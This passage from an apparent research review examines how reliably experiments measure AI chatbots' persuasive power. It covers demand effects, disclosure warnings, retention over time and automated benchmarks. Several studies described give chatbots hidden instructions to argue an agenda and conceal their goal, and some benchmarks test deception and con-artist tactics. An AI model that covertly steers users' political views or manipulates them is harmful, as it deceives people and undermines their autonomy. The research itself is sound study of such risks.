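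Such a test needs many participants, because a signature is a yes-or-no outcome and reveals little about each person. If about half the participants sign, a study needs roughly 4,400 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models, or about 1,600 per model for a difference of 5 points.

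## Do survey experiments overstate the effect? Disclosure, warnings and eight weeks of ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot and then asked for their opinion. The resulting scores could overstate the chatbot's influence in ordinary life, because some participants report a change of mind to be helpful and because people outside a study rarely have such conversations.

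### Trying to be a good participant

The psychologist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people in experiments try to be "good subjects" by working out what the researcher hopes to find and behaving in a way that confirms it. The cues they use to work this out are the *demand characteristics* that weakened Anthropic's test.

A persuasive chat gives participants unusually clear hints about the answer the study is looking for. Someone rates a policy at 40, spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for it, and then sees the same question again. They may answer 50 partly out of politeness. Subtracting the change after a neutral chat doesn't remove this politeness. If the chatbot really moves opinion by 8 points and politeness adds 3, the measured effect is 11 points.

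Repeating the question can also make the measured effect too small, because some people want to look consistent or hard to fool. Researchers therefore have to measure the net effect of such motives, and they have tried several methods.

### Telling participants the hypothesis

If people want to please the researcher, telling them what the researcher expects should make the effect larger. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this with more than 12,000 people and five well-known political science experiments. One of the five examined whether people prefer news from an outlet that favours their party. Some participants got no information about the purpose, some got a hint, and others read the hypothesis in full. The quantity of interest is a difference between two effects:

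demand effect = (treated − control, among people told the hypothesis) − (treated − control, among people not told)

Mummolo and Peterson told some participants in survey experiments what the hypothesis was. On average, the change this made to the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero. They then offered some people 25 cents to answer in line with the hypothesis. The offer raised the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and by about 5 in another. It had no detectable effect on people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

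Some participants might have guessed the hypothesis unaided, which would inflate the effect even in the group that was told nothing. To check, Mummolo and Peterson looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment and then took part in a second. The second experiment's effect was 6 percentage points larger among them, though the difference was not statistically significant. These people made up only 38% of the sample, so even if a wish to please caused the whole difference, it would raise the average effect by only 2 or 3 points, from about 18 to 21.

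*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests another explanation for the null result. Perhaps participants don't act on the researcher's wishes because they barely read the survey. Mummolo and Peterson's data partly support this, since many people couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it.

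Inattention offers less protection in a chatbot study, where people have to read and answer several messages. The purpose is also easier to guess. Mummolo and Peterson argue that participants in a typical survey experiment see only one version of the material and would have to imagine the others to know which answer helps. Someone who has just argued with a chatbot about nuclear power can tell which answer helps without imagining another version. So the null result is only moderately reassuring about persuasion scores.

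### Creating demand on purpose

Economists have developed a method that doesn't require knowing how strong the ordinary hints are. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth deliberately push participants in both directions and use the results as limits. Here is how it could work for a chatbot, with invented average ratings:

| | Told that researchers expect high ratings | Told that researchers expect low ratings |
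|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 60 | 56 |
| Neutral chat | 48 | 45 |

The smallest plausible effect is 8 points, the difference between persuaded people who felt pushed down (56) and neutral-chat people who felt pushed up (48). The largest is 15 points, the difference between persuaded people who felt pushed up (60) and neutral-chat people who felt pushed down (45). The true effect lies between 8 and 15 points if the deliberate hints are at least as strong as the accidental ones and people don't defy them.

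De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth applied their method to standard economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, and concluded that demand effects were modest. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But in many economic games participants lose money by pleasing the researcher, while survey participants can move a slider without losing any.

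### Asking once or twice

A third method tests whether asking people's opinions before the treatment changes the result. Researchers randomly assign some people to answer before and after the treatment, and others to answer only afterwards. If being asked twice leads people to change their answers out of politeness, the effect should be larger in the first group.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found little difference between asking once and asking twice in their six studies. In the larger replication by Jordan and colleagues, asking twice made effects about 20% smaller on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%), the opposite of what a polite shift would produce. The reduction was 54% among people who could correctly report whether their answer had changed, and only 2% among the rest. This suggests that some people remembered their first answer and stuck to it. Jordan and colleagues treat the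 evidence as only suggestive, because the treatment itself affected how many people reported correctly.

Many participants couldn't have shifted their answers deliberately. Of those whose answer changed, half said their view had stayed about the same, and another 11% thought it had moved in the opposite direction.

This comparison can't detect all demand effects, however. When a chatbot argues hard for one side, participants can tell which answer it is steering them toward, even if they answer only once. If that hint adds 3 points in both designs, the comparison will show no difference, and both scores will still include those 3 points.

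*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a further check with a donation experiment, in which participants who wanted to be polite had to give up real money. Politeness is an even weaker explanation for the AI's lead over professional canvassers, because people who talked with a canvasser received the same request.

### Disclosing what the chatbot wants

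In 2026, two teams tested what happens when people learn that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. They mainly wanted to protect users, but their results are also relevant to demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want.

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 British adults. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, discussed it for two to six rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for the policy, and then rated it again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose the policies from those in the British study of 707 issues on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive. Everyone learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot behaved the same way in all three groups, which differed only in the notice around it.

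| Notice | Participants | Average rise in support, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference. It gave participants almost no new information, since 98–99% of them in every group knew they had talked with an AI chatbot. A few days after the experiment ended, the European Union began requiring chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking with AI, so the experiment tested the reasoning behind the new rule.

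The third notice quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue a particular side, persuade with facts and hide its goal. This roughly halved the effect. The adjusted difference from the label alone was 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). On seven-point scales, these participants rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative and reported 0.49 points more counterarguing, but they were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller effect.

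### A general warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a broader warning, which explained that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two studies, 3,208 Americans either saw a warning or didn't, then talked with a model trying to change their minds.

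In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The score averaged four opinion questions and a choice about which of two organisations should get a $100 donation. The warning lowered this score by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, though the 95% interval just included zero. A version that also told people which side the model would argue reduced it by 3.5 points. The two versions did not differ significantly, so people didn't seem to need that extra detail to resist the model.

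Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut opinion change by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. The results differ because the two averages weight topics differently, and the change without a warning varied greatly between topics.

Neither team included a group that had no persuasive conversation. As in the GPT-4 experiment on conspiracy beliefs, this affects the percentage by which an effect shrank, but not the difference in points. If 2 of the points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment would have appeared without persuasion, the disclosure cut the real effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by 59% instead of 50%. In the American studies, regression to the mean is a likely source of such points, because the model argued against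 each participant's starting attitude unless it was between 40 and 60.

### Does the smaller effect rule out politeness?

The effect fell by half when participants saw a notice stating the chatbot's goal. If they were mostly trying to please, the effect should have grown, because they now knew which answer to give. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which people are eager to help and lack only that knowledge.

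But a disclosure can also provoke resistance, which could hide an increase in politeness. Psychologists have long found that people resist when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and the extra counterarguing fits this explanation. A warning may also change what people think the researcher wants. Someone who has just read that chatbots can manipulate people may conclude that a good participant stands firm. The table gives three invented accounts of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, all of which fit it exactly.

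| Account | No notice | Instructions disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| No politeness, only resistance | 12.6 real + 0 polite = 12.6 | 6.3 real + 0 polite = 6.3 |
| Politeness grows, but resistance outweighs it | 8.6 real + 4 polite = 12.6 | 1.3 real + 5 polite = 6.3 |
| The notice makes standing firm the polite answer | 12.6 real + 0 polite = 12.6 | 10.3 real − 4 polite = 6.3 |

A better test would vary what participants think the researchers expect without changing what they know about the chatbot. Half could read that the researchers expect most people to be convinced, and the other half that they expect most people to keep their views. If both halves gave similar answers, politeness would be unlikely to explain much of the score.

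The size of the reduction may also depend on the topic. The warning that Costello and colleagues gave conspiracy believers reduced the effect only slightly. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political opinions.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

Even if every reported change were sincere, a survey experiment would only estimate what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares such a conversation with covert persuasion during everyday use.

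They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for about four weeks before the experiment began. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- **Covert persuasion** (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone.
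- **One open conversation** (632 people): the chatbot was unmodified for eight weeks, and the final survey then included a chat that openly argued against the participant's view.
- **Control** (1,106 people): the chatbot was unmodified, and the final survey included a chat about autumn.

People in the covert group also had the chat about autumn. The chatbot argued a randomly chosen side with the few participants who started out neutral.

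The covert instruction allowed the chatbot to add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation, when the conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because many Americans have no settled view of it and because it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. They paid participants $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

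Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

### The same effect in three units

The final survey asked three questions about basic income on five-point scales. Velez and colleagues measured the covert effect before the survey's open conversation and the effect of that conversation immediately after it.

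| Unit | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in an imagined yes-or-no vote | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation was about ten times as effective when measured in the first two units. Its effect of 0.49 points on the scale from 1 to 5 equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the results of the British experiments. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.069 standard deviations, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

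The 21-point figure comes from one of the three questions, the one about a payment of $1,500 a month. Velez and colleagues treated the two supportive answers, 4 and 5, as votes for the proposal, and the other three, including neutral, as votes against. They counted the votes for whichever side the chatbot had argued for. They chose this rule after the experiment, and participants didn't cast a vote.

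Splitting a scale this way counts only movement across the dividing line. Suppose 100 people support basic income, 50 answering 4 and 50 answering 5. A chatbot argues against the policy, and 50 of them lower their answer by one point. The average falls by 0.5, whichever 50 they are.

| Who moves | Fall in the average | Fall in votes for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people go from 5 to 4 | 0.5 points | 0 percentage points |
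| 25 go from 5 to 4, and 25 from 4 to 3 | 0.5 points | 25 percentage points |
| 50 people go from 4 to 3 | 0.5 points | 50 percentage points |

The number of votes that change therefore depends on how many people start next to the line. If all opinions formed one bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations could move at most 14% of people across the line. The result here can be larger because supporters and opponents each cluster on their own side, so many may start one step away. Answers to the $1,500 question may also have shifted more than the average for the three questions.

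The line also makes supporters' votes easier to change than opponents' votes. A supporter who moves one step from 4 to neutral counts as a changed vote, but an opponent who moves one step from 2 to neutral doesn't. That matters because about 60% of the participants started as supporters, and the chatbot argued against the policy with them. If neutral answers had counted as votes in favour, opponents' votes would have been easier to change, and the total would probably have differed.

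Measured in votes, the open conversation looks about 20 times as effective as the covert campaign, rather than 10 times, but that ratio is close to meaningless because the covert effect of 1 point has an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero.

### Dividing by the people who met the topic

The 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to covert persuasion, including the 40% who never met the topic. Statisticians call this an *intention-to-treat effect*. Dividing it by the exposed share gives a rough effect per exposed person:

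0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057, or about 0.06 standard deviations

The exposure correction in the persuasion rate uses the same division. It assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only among people who encountered the topic and had no effect on the other 40%. That would be wrong if, for example, the instruction changed the tone of other economic answers. The division also assumes that the comparison groups encountered no such arguments.

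Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition of exposure, hearing the assigned side at least once, because some mentions of basic income didn't argue that side. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who met this definition by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations per exposed person, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. Under either definition, the effect per exposed person is less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. Low exposure could explain the whole gap only if the chatbot had reached just 9% or so of the group (0.034 / 0.36 = 0.09).

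### What else differed between the groups

The instruction and the models can't explain the rest, because both were persuasive under other conditions. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. In an earlier test on the same service, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a model that had a hidden instruction to defend it. Attitudes moved by 0.17, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden attempt to persuade could work when people were already discussing the topic.

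The covert group saw much less text about basic income. Sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and they appeared as asides in conversations about something else. To test whether more of these asides persuaded people more, Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but they weren't detectably more persuaded. The test is weak, though, because its interval allows the effect to be 0.038 larger for someone one standard deviation above the average in predicted openings, which would more than double it.

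Participants rated the chat in the open attempt 1.55 standard deviations higher than the autumn chat on whether it was trying to persuade them. The disclosure and warning experiments suggest that this awareness should have reduced the effect, so openness makes the gap between the two groups harder to explain. However, openness also let the chatbot stay on the subject and argue at length, which may help explain the gap.

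The timing of the question also differed, since people in the open group answered straight after the argument, while others might have last heard about basic income weeks before. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or about 0.14 per exposed person. Among those with an opening in the previous seven days, it was 0.059. The effect may fade quickly, but these groups depend on how people used the service, so they may differ in other ways.

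Finally, the open group had the strongest demand characteristics, because its members answered three questions, heard an argument and then answered the same questions again within one paid survey. People in the covert group had little reason to connect their answers to a passing remark from days earlier. But to explain the whole remaining gap, politeness would have to add about 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Mummolo and Peterson's most pessimistic estimate is 3% of the scale, which would be about 0.12 points here. Politeness could have a stronger effect in a chat than in their experiments, but it would have to be more than three times as strong to explain the gap.

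### Could covert persuasion still have larger effects?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into long political arguments. A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often, but users and auditors would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, participants found the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues recommend that future tests also measure how often persuasive content reaches people.

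Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that the large effects found in studies haven't shown up in the real world. That absence is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because a one-percentage-point change would be very hard to detect among everything else that moves an election.

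A small average effect can also add up across many users. The 0.034 average includes people whom the message never reached, and a provider could apply a hidden instruction to every user at no extra cost. On these figures, an open campaign would have to get more than 9% of the same users into a full conversation to have a larger total effect. In practice the threshold might be lower, because the researchers paid people to use the service often and added features that brought up the economy.

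Other parts of the design may have made the covert effect smaller than a company could achieve. The chatbot made its case in a sentence or two, and a company that cared less about detection could allow longer arguments. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train the model to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the experiment, and they knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company could also tilt answers on many political subjects, which would give it more chances to persuade but also give auditors more chances to find the bias.

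Some evidence suggests that people can fail to notice an influence on their views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in the moral judgements of 53 people after conversations with a chatbot designed to shift them. Participants rated that chatbot and a neutral one about equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people were unaware of the influence. But a non-significant difference among 53 people is weak evidence that they were unaware. The experiment also presented the subject to every participant, which removed the main obstacle in the field experiment.

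The field experiment also does not show what years of exposure would do. The weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing, but nearly half of the people who encountered the topic at all first did so in the last three weeks. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

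## Follow-up surveys: how much of the effect lasts

Several teams whose experiments had a larger immediate effect surveyed their participants again between a week and ten months later. In most of these follow-ups, more than half of the effect had disappeared. If some models' effects fade faster than others', a ranking of models from the day of the conversation may be wrong a month later.

### Calculating retention

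Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate effect in the same people:

retention = (P₂ − C₂) / (P₁ − C₁)

P and C are the mean ratings of the persuaded group and the comparison group, straight after the conversation (1) and at the follow-up (2). In this invented example, a news story raises support in both groups between the two surveys:

| | Before | Straight after | One month later |
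|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded group | 50 | 62 | 58 |
| Comparison group | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **10** | **3** |

At follow-up, the persuaded group was still 8 points above its starting opinion, but the comparison group had risen by 5 points without any persuasion. The model's effect had therefore shrunk from 10 points to 3, so retention is 30%. Using only the persuaded group, which kept 8 of its original 12 points, would give 67%.

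The immediate and follow-up effects must come from the same people, because those who return for the follow-up may have reacted differently from the start. Suppose half the participants are attentive, move by 14 points and keep 7, while the other half move by 6 and keep none. The average effect falls from 10 points to 3.5, so 35% of it lasts. If all the attentive participants return but only half of the others do, the average effect among returners falls from 11.3 points to 4.7, or 41% of its original size. Dividing the returners' 4.7 by everyone's immediate 10 would give 47%. Using the same people for both effects brings the estimate closer to the true 35%, but it can't show how much of the effect lasted among those who didn't return.

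Retention also needs an uncertainty range, which can be wide because the immediate and later effects are both estimates. If the immediate effect is large and precisely estimated, dividing both ends of the later effect's interval by it gives a rough range.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tests how the gap between each intervention and a neutral chat changed over two weeks, rather than using the ratio. The comparison includes 444 people who answered both surveys. The test only detects a gap that has grown, so an intervention whose effect lasted in full would normally fail it.

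### Five to ten months after a conversation

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues sent a new survey to the participants who had talked with AI, canvassers or debating champions. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed British policies, 2,782 rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect, in points | Effect at follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up | Retention |
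|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

At follow-up, AI's lead over humans had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5 (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). The experiment can't show that AI's effect lasts better, because the rough ranges for retention overlap, at 3% to 26% for AI and −15% to 26% for humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of counterarguments, and opinions that change without much thought tend to change back sooner. They saw no sign of this, but the ranges are too wide to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

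They also gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7p to 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. Fading matters less for donations than for opinions, because the charity keeps the money it received the first time, while a changed opinion has to last until the person votes or otherwise acts on it.

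### One effect in seven surveys

The most detailed record of how the effect fades comes from the test about social media that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. One version of the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, and the other gave both sides. The researchers surveyed participants once while the instructions were active and six times after removing them.

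| Weeks after the first survey | Effect, in standard deviations | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | |
| 3 | 0.101 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.062 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.067 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.083 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.060 | 35% |
| about 9 | 0.027 | 16% |

Each effect has a standard error of about 0.04, so the apparent recovery in week 7 is probably noise. The 58% retention after three weeks has a 95% interval from roughly 16% to 102%, which is consistent with anything from a nearly complete loss to full retention. (A slightly different way of standardising the answers makes the first effect 0.168 and retention 60%.) The drop by the last survey is much larger than its margin of error, so the effect did fade, but the data can't show how quickly at each stage.

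Between 52% and 66% of participants answered each survey. Each estimate includes everyone who answered that week, so the estimates don't all come from exactly the same people.

The effect may have lasted longer for some beliefs than for others. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 standard deviations at first, and was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower eight weeks later. Agreement that social media does more good than harm rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, and the rise was no longer detectable three weeks later. People may remember a claim about the evidence for longer than they keep a new overall judgement. But the second effect was so small at first that the later surveys could easily have missed what remained.

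### Three retention figures from one election study

The team behind *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* surveyed its American participants again more than a month after a model had argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About 84% returned. The best-known result is that roughly a third of the effect lasted, which the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* treats as evidence that the first shifts were not merely volatile. The study's supplement gives three estimates for candidate preference:

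- **34%**, from a regression that predicts each person's change after a month from their change straight after the conversation, adjusting for their first answer
- **25%**, from the same regression, assuming that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their first answer
- **26%**, from comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups at the follow-up, where the remaining effect was not significantly different from zero

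Only the 26% figure is one difference between groups divided by another. The regression can give a large figure even if the model persuaded nobody. Suppose each person has a fixed opinion, and each answer is that opinion plus random noise. Among people who gave the same first answer, those with a higher second answer tend to have a higher fixed opinion, so their third answer tends to be higher too. If every pair of answers correlates at *r*, the regression gives r / (1 + r). When *r* is 0.9, that is 0.47, which would look as if 47% of the effect had lasted even though there was no effect.

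The researchers preferred the regression because it is better at detecting small lasting effects. In their simulations, it found a significant result in 85% of the settings they tried, while comparing the groups did so in 41%. But the simulations assumed that the model caused the whole change between the first two answers, with none of it due to random noise. The researchers also argue that little else could have changed people's opinions during a conversation of about eight minutes, but people's answers can vary randomly even when their opinions haven't changed.

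The methods' results differ most for voting intentions. In the regression, 50% of the change in intending to vote for Harris lasted, as did 63% of the change for Trump. In the comparison of groups, the effect on intending to vote for Harris fell from 3.06 percentage points to 2.97 (97% retained), and the effect for Trump fell from 2.22 to 0.04 (2% retained). Both follow-up intervals are about 5 points wide and are compatible with both the regression's figures and full retention, so the study is weak evidence for any particular percentage.

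### Why the figures are hard to compare

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured how warmly people feel towards the other party, and reported that 21% of the effect remained after one week, with a rough range of 5% to 37%. By contrast, Nieman Lab quotes the 2024 article on conspiracy theories as reporting that its effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". Costello and colleagues later corrected the dataset, and its description still reports an effect after two months. The 2025 study of British policy issues by Hackenburg and colleagues measured retention only for GPT-4o, and found that 36% of the effect remained for the first conversation and 42% for the second.

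| Topic | Time since the conversation | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings towards the other party | 1 week | 21% |
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks after the first survey | 58% |
| British policies, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| American presidential candidates | more than 1 month | 26% |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | about 100% |
| British policies, six AI models pooled | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

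Time alone can't explain this order, since the shortest follow-up has one of the lowest figures and a two-month follow-up has the highest.

How much of the effect lasts may depend on the topic. Someone who learns that the main evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may hear nothing afterwards that restores their belief, whereas voters hear about parties and candidates every day. It may also depend on starting attitude. In the experiment on feelings towards the other party, the remaining warmth was concentrated among the most extreme partisans, but the difference between them and the others was not statistically significant.

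Small studies can easily make one kind of belief seem to last longer than another. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared a model that favoured following moral rules with one that favoured the best overall outcome. The first model's effect faded significantly and the second's did not, so the paper suggests that persistence may depend on the moral principle. If both effects declined, they fell by about 0.32 and 0.20 standard deviations of the individual changes. With roughly 60 people per group, chance could easily produce that difference.

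*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports effects lasting up to two weeks. Its main test combines ratings from before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up, so a large immediate change could make the result significant even if much of that change had faded by the follow-up.

What people hear between the surveys can also change the result. In their first experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues followed the misleading conversation with one that corrected its false claims. The misleading conversation raised belief by 13.6 points, and the correction lowered it by 19.2, to well below where it had started. A follow-up survey after the correction would have found negative retention. The correction came immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work as well on a belief someone had held for a month.

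Even an ordinary survey experiment may include something like a correction. At the end of the first session, participants in the 2025 British study received a debrief explaining the study. If the debrief made them doubt the model's arguments, the effect would fade faster than after a covert campaign with no debrief.

Ceilings distort retention less than they distort point shifts, because they reduce both the immediate and the later effect. Suppose true opinion on an issue averages 85, with the same spread as in the earlier ceiling example. A true shift that fades from 10 points to 4 would be recorded as fading from 6.5 to 2.8, so retention would be measured as 43% instead of 40%.

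### Lasting effects and politeness

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects that persist for months are hard to explain by inattention or by participants giving the answers they think the researchers want, because participants have a much stronger cue about what the researchers want straight after the conversation than months later. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, since few people would remember after ten months which side a stranger had argued on a particular policy and then adjust their answer to be helpful.

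This argument is much weaker for the other 11 points, which could have been real changes of opinion that faded, polite answers, or a mixture. Suppose an immediate effect of 12 points consists of 9 points of real change and 3 points of polite answers, and 4 points of real change remain a month later. Measured retention is 4 / 12 = 33%, but 4 / 9 = 44% of the real change lasted. Polite answers that are gone by the follow-up therefore make retention look too low.

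A real effect can disappear because people forget arguments and hear new ones. A lasting effect doesn't completely rule out demand effects either, especially after a week or two, when some people may remember their last answer and repeat it to look consistent.

### When the less persuasive model wins

Suppose model X shifts opinion by 12 points and keeps 30% of the effect after a month, while model Y shifts it by 8 points and keeps 50%. If each model's effect continues to shrink at the same monthly rate, the remaining effects are:

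| | Straight after | Two weeks | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12.0 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Model Y | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Model X is 50% more persuasive than Y at first, but after about 24 days Y's remaining effect is larger. A campaign that can reach voters the night before an election would therefore do better with X, while one that has to reach them a month earlier would do slightly better with Y.

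None of these studies shows whether real models differ in this way. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up only GPT-4o. Their later experiments used six models, but their main retention figure pools all of them. Velez and colleagues' participants used a mixture of two models. The closest comparison is between AI and human persuaders, whose ranking stayed the same.

Telling 3.6 from 4.0 would take an enormous study. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 18 points after adjustment for starting attitude, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points requires:

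2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18² / 0.4² ≈ 32,000 people per model

This sample size counts only people who answer the follow-up, so if 70% return, the researchers would have to start with about 45,000 per model. The immediate difference between X and Y is ten times as large, so detecting it takes about 320 people per model, a hundredth of the number who must answer the follow-up.

In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had 2,782 people, the 95% interval for AI's lead over humans was 1.9 points wide. Detecting 0.4 points reliably would take about 11 or 12 times as many people, or roughly 32,000 in total. This is fewer than the formula gives because participants in those experiments had about four conversations each.

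It would be easier to show that more of Y's effect lasts, since the shares remaining, 50% for Y and 30% for X, are far apart. One to two thousand returning participants in each group, including a comparison group, would probably be enough for this, but too few to show which model was ahead after a month. To find out which model is ahead, researchers could also wait longer. If each effect kept fading at its own rate, Y's lead would grow to 0.9 points after two months, which researchers could detect with about 6,000 returning participants per model.

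## Nine automated tests on the same fifteen models

Comparing how long two models' persuasive effects last can take tens of thousands of participants. Many researchers avoid recruiting so many people by having another AI model play the person being persuaded. This also lets them test fraud and deception that would be unethical to try on people. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review, found 30 such automated methods in 27 papers.

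*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) applied nine published methods to the same fifteen models to check whether the methods agree on which models persuade best. The models ranged from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. In three of the original studies, each model had argued against itself, so a persuasive model could score badly just because it was hard to persuade. Using one persuadee for all fifteen models removes that problem.

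| Test | What the tested model does | Score | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | argues for a claim about a social or political issue | change in the persuadee's agreement, as a share of headroom | rational |
| Reduce Meat | encourages a simulated person to eat less meat | change in stated intention, −6 to +6 | rational |
| Rationale | defends choosing one argument over another | share of comparisons won against a text by GPT-4 | rational |
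| Rewrite Text | makes a human text more persuasive | rating by a small model trained on human judgements | rational |
| Benign Request | talks a reluctant persuadee into something harmless | judge's rating of the attempt, 1 to 5 | rational |
| False Claim | writes misleading evidence for a false answer | share of attempts after which the persuadee gives that answer | manipulative |
| MakeMePay | plays a con artist asking for money | average amount received, out of $100 | manipulative |
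| MakeMeSay | gets the persuadee to say a secret codeword | share of games won | manipulative |
| Mislead Debate | defends a wrong answer against two other agents | shift in the others' answers | manipulative |

MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are the two games from OpenAI's safety reports. In MakeMeSay, the model wins only if the persuadee says the codeword first and can't guess it afterwards.

A task counts as manipulative here if the model can't reach its goal without manipulating the persuadee. Benign Request therefore counts as rational, although its prompt lists fifteen manipulative strategies the model can use. The test comes from *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025). Its score is the judge's rating of the attempt and doesn't depend on whether the persuadee agreed to the request.

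### How far the rankings agree

Dollars and win rates have no common unit, so Dementaviciute and colleagues compared only the order in which each test put the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

when there are no ties. Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four of the differences are 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

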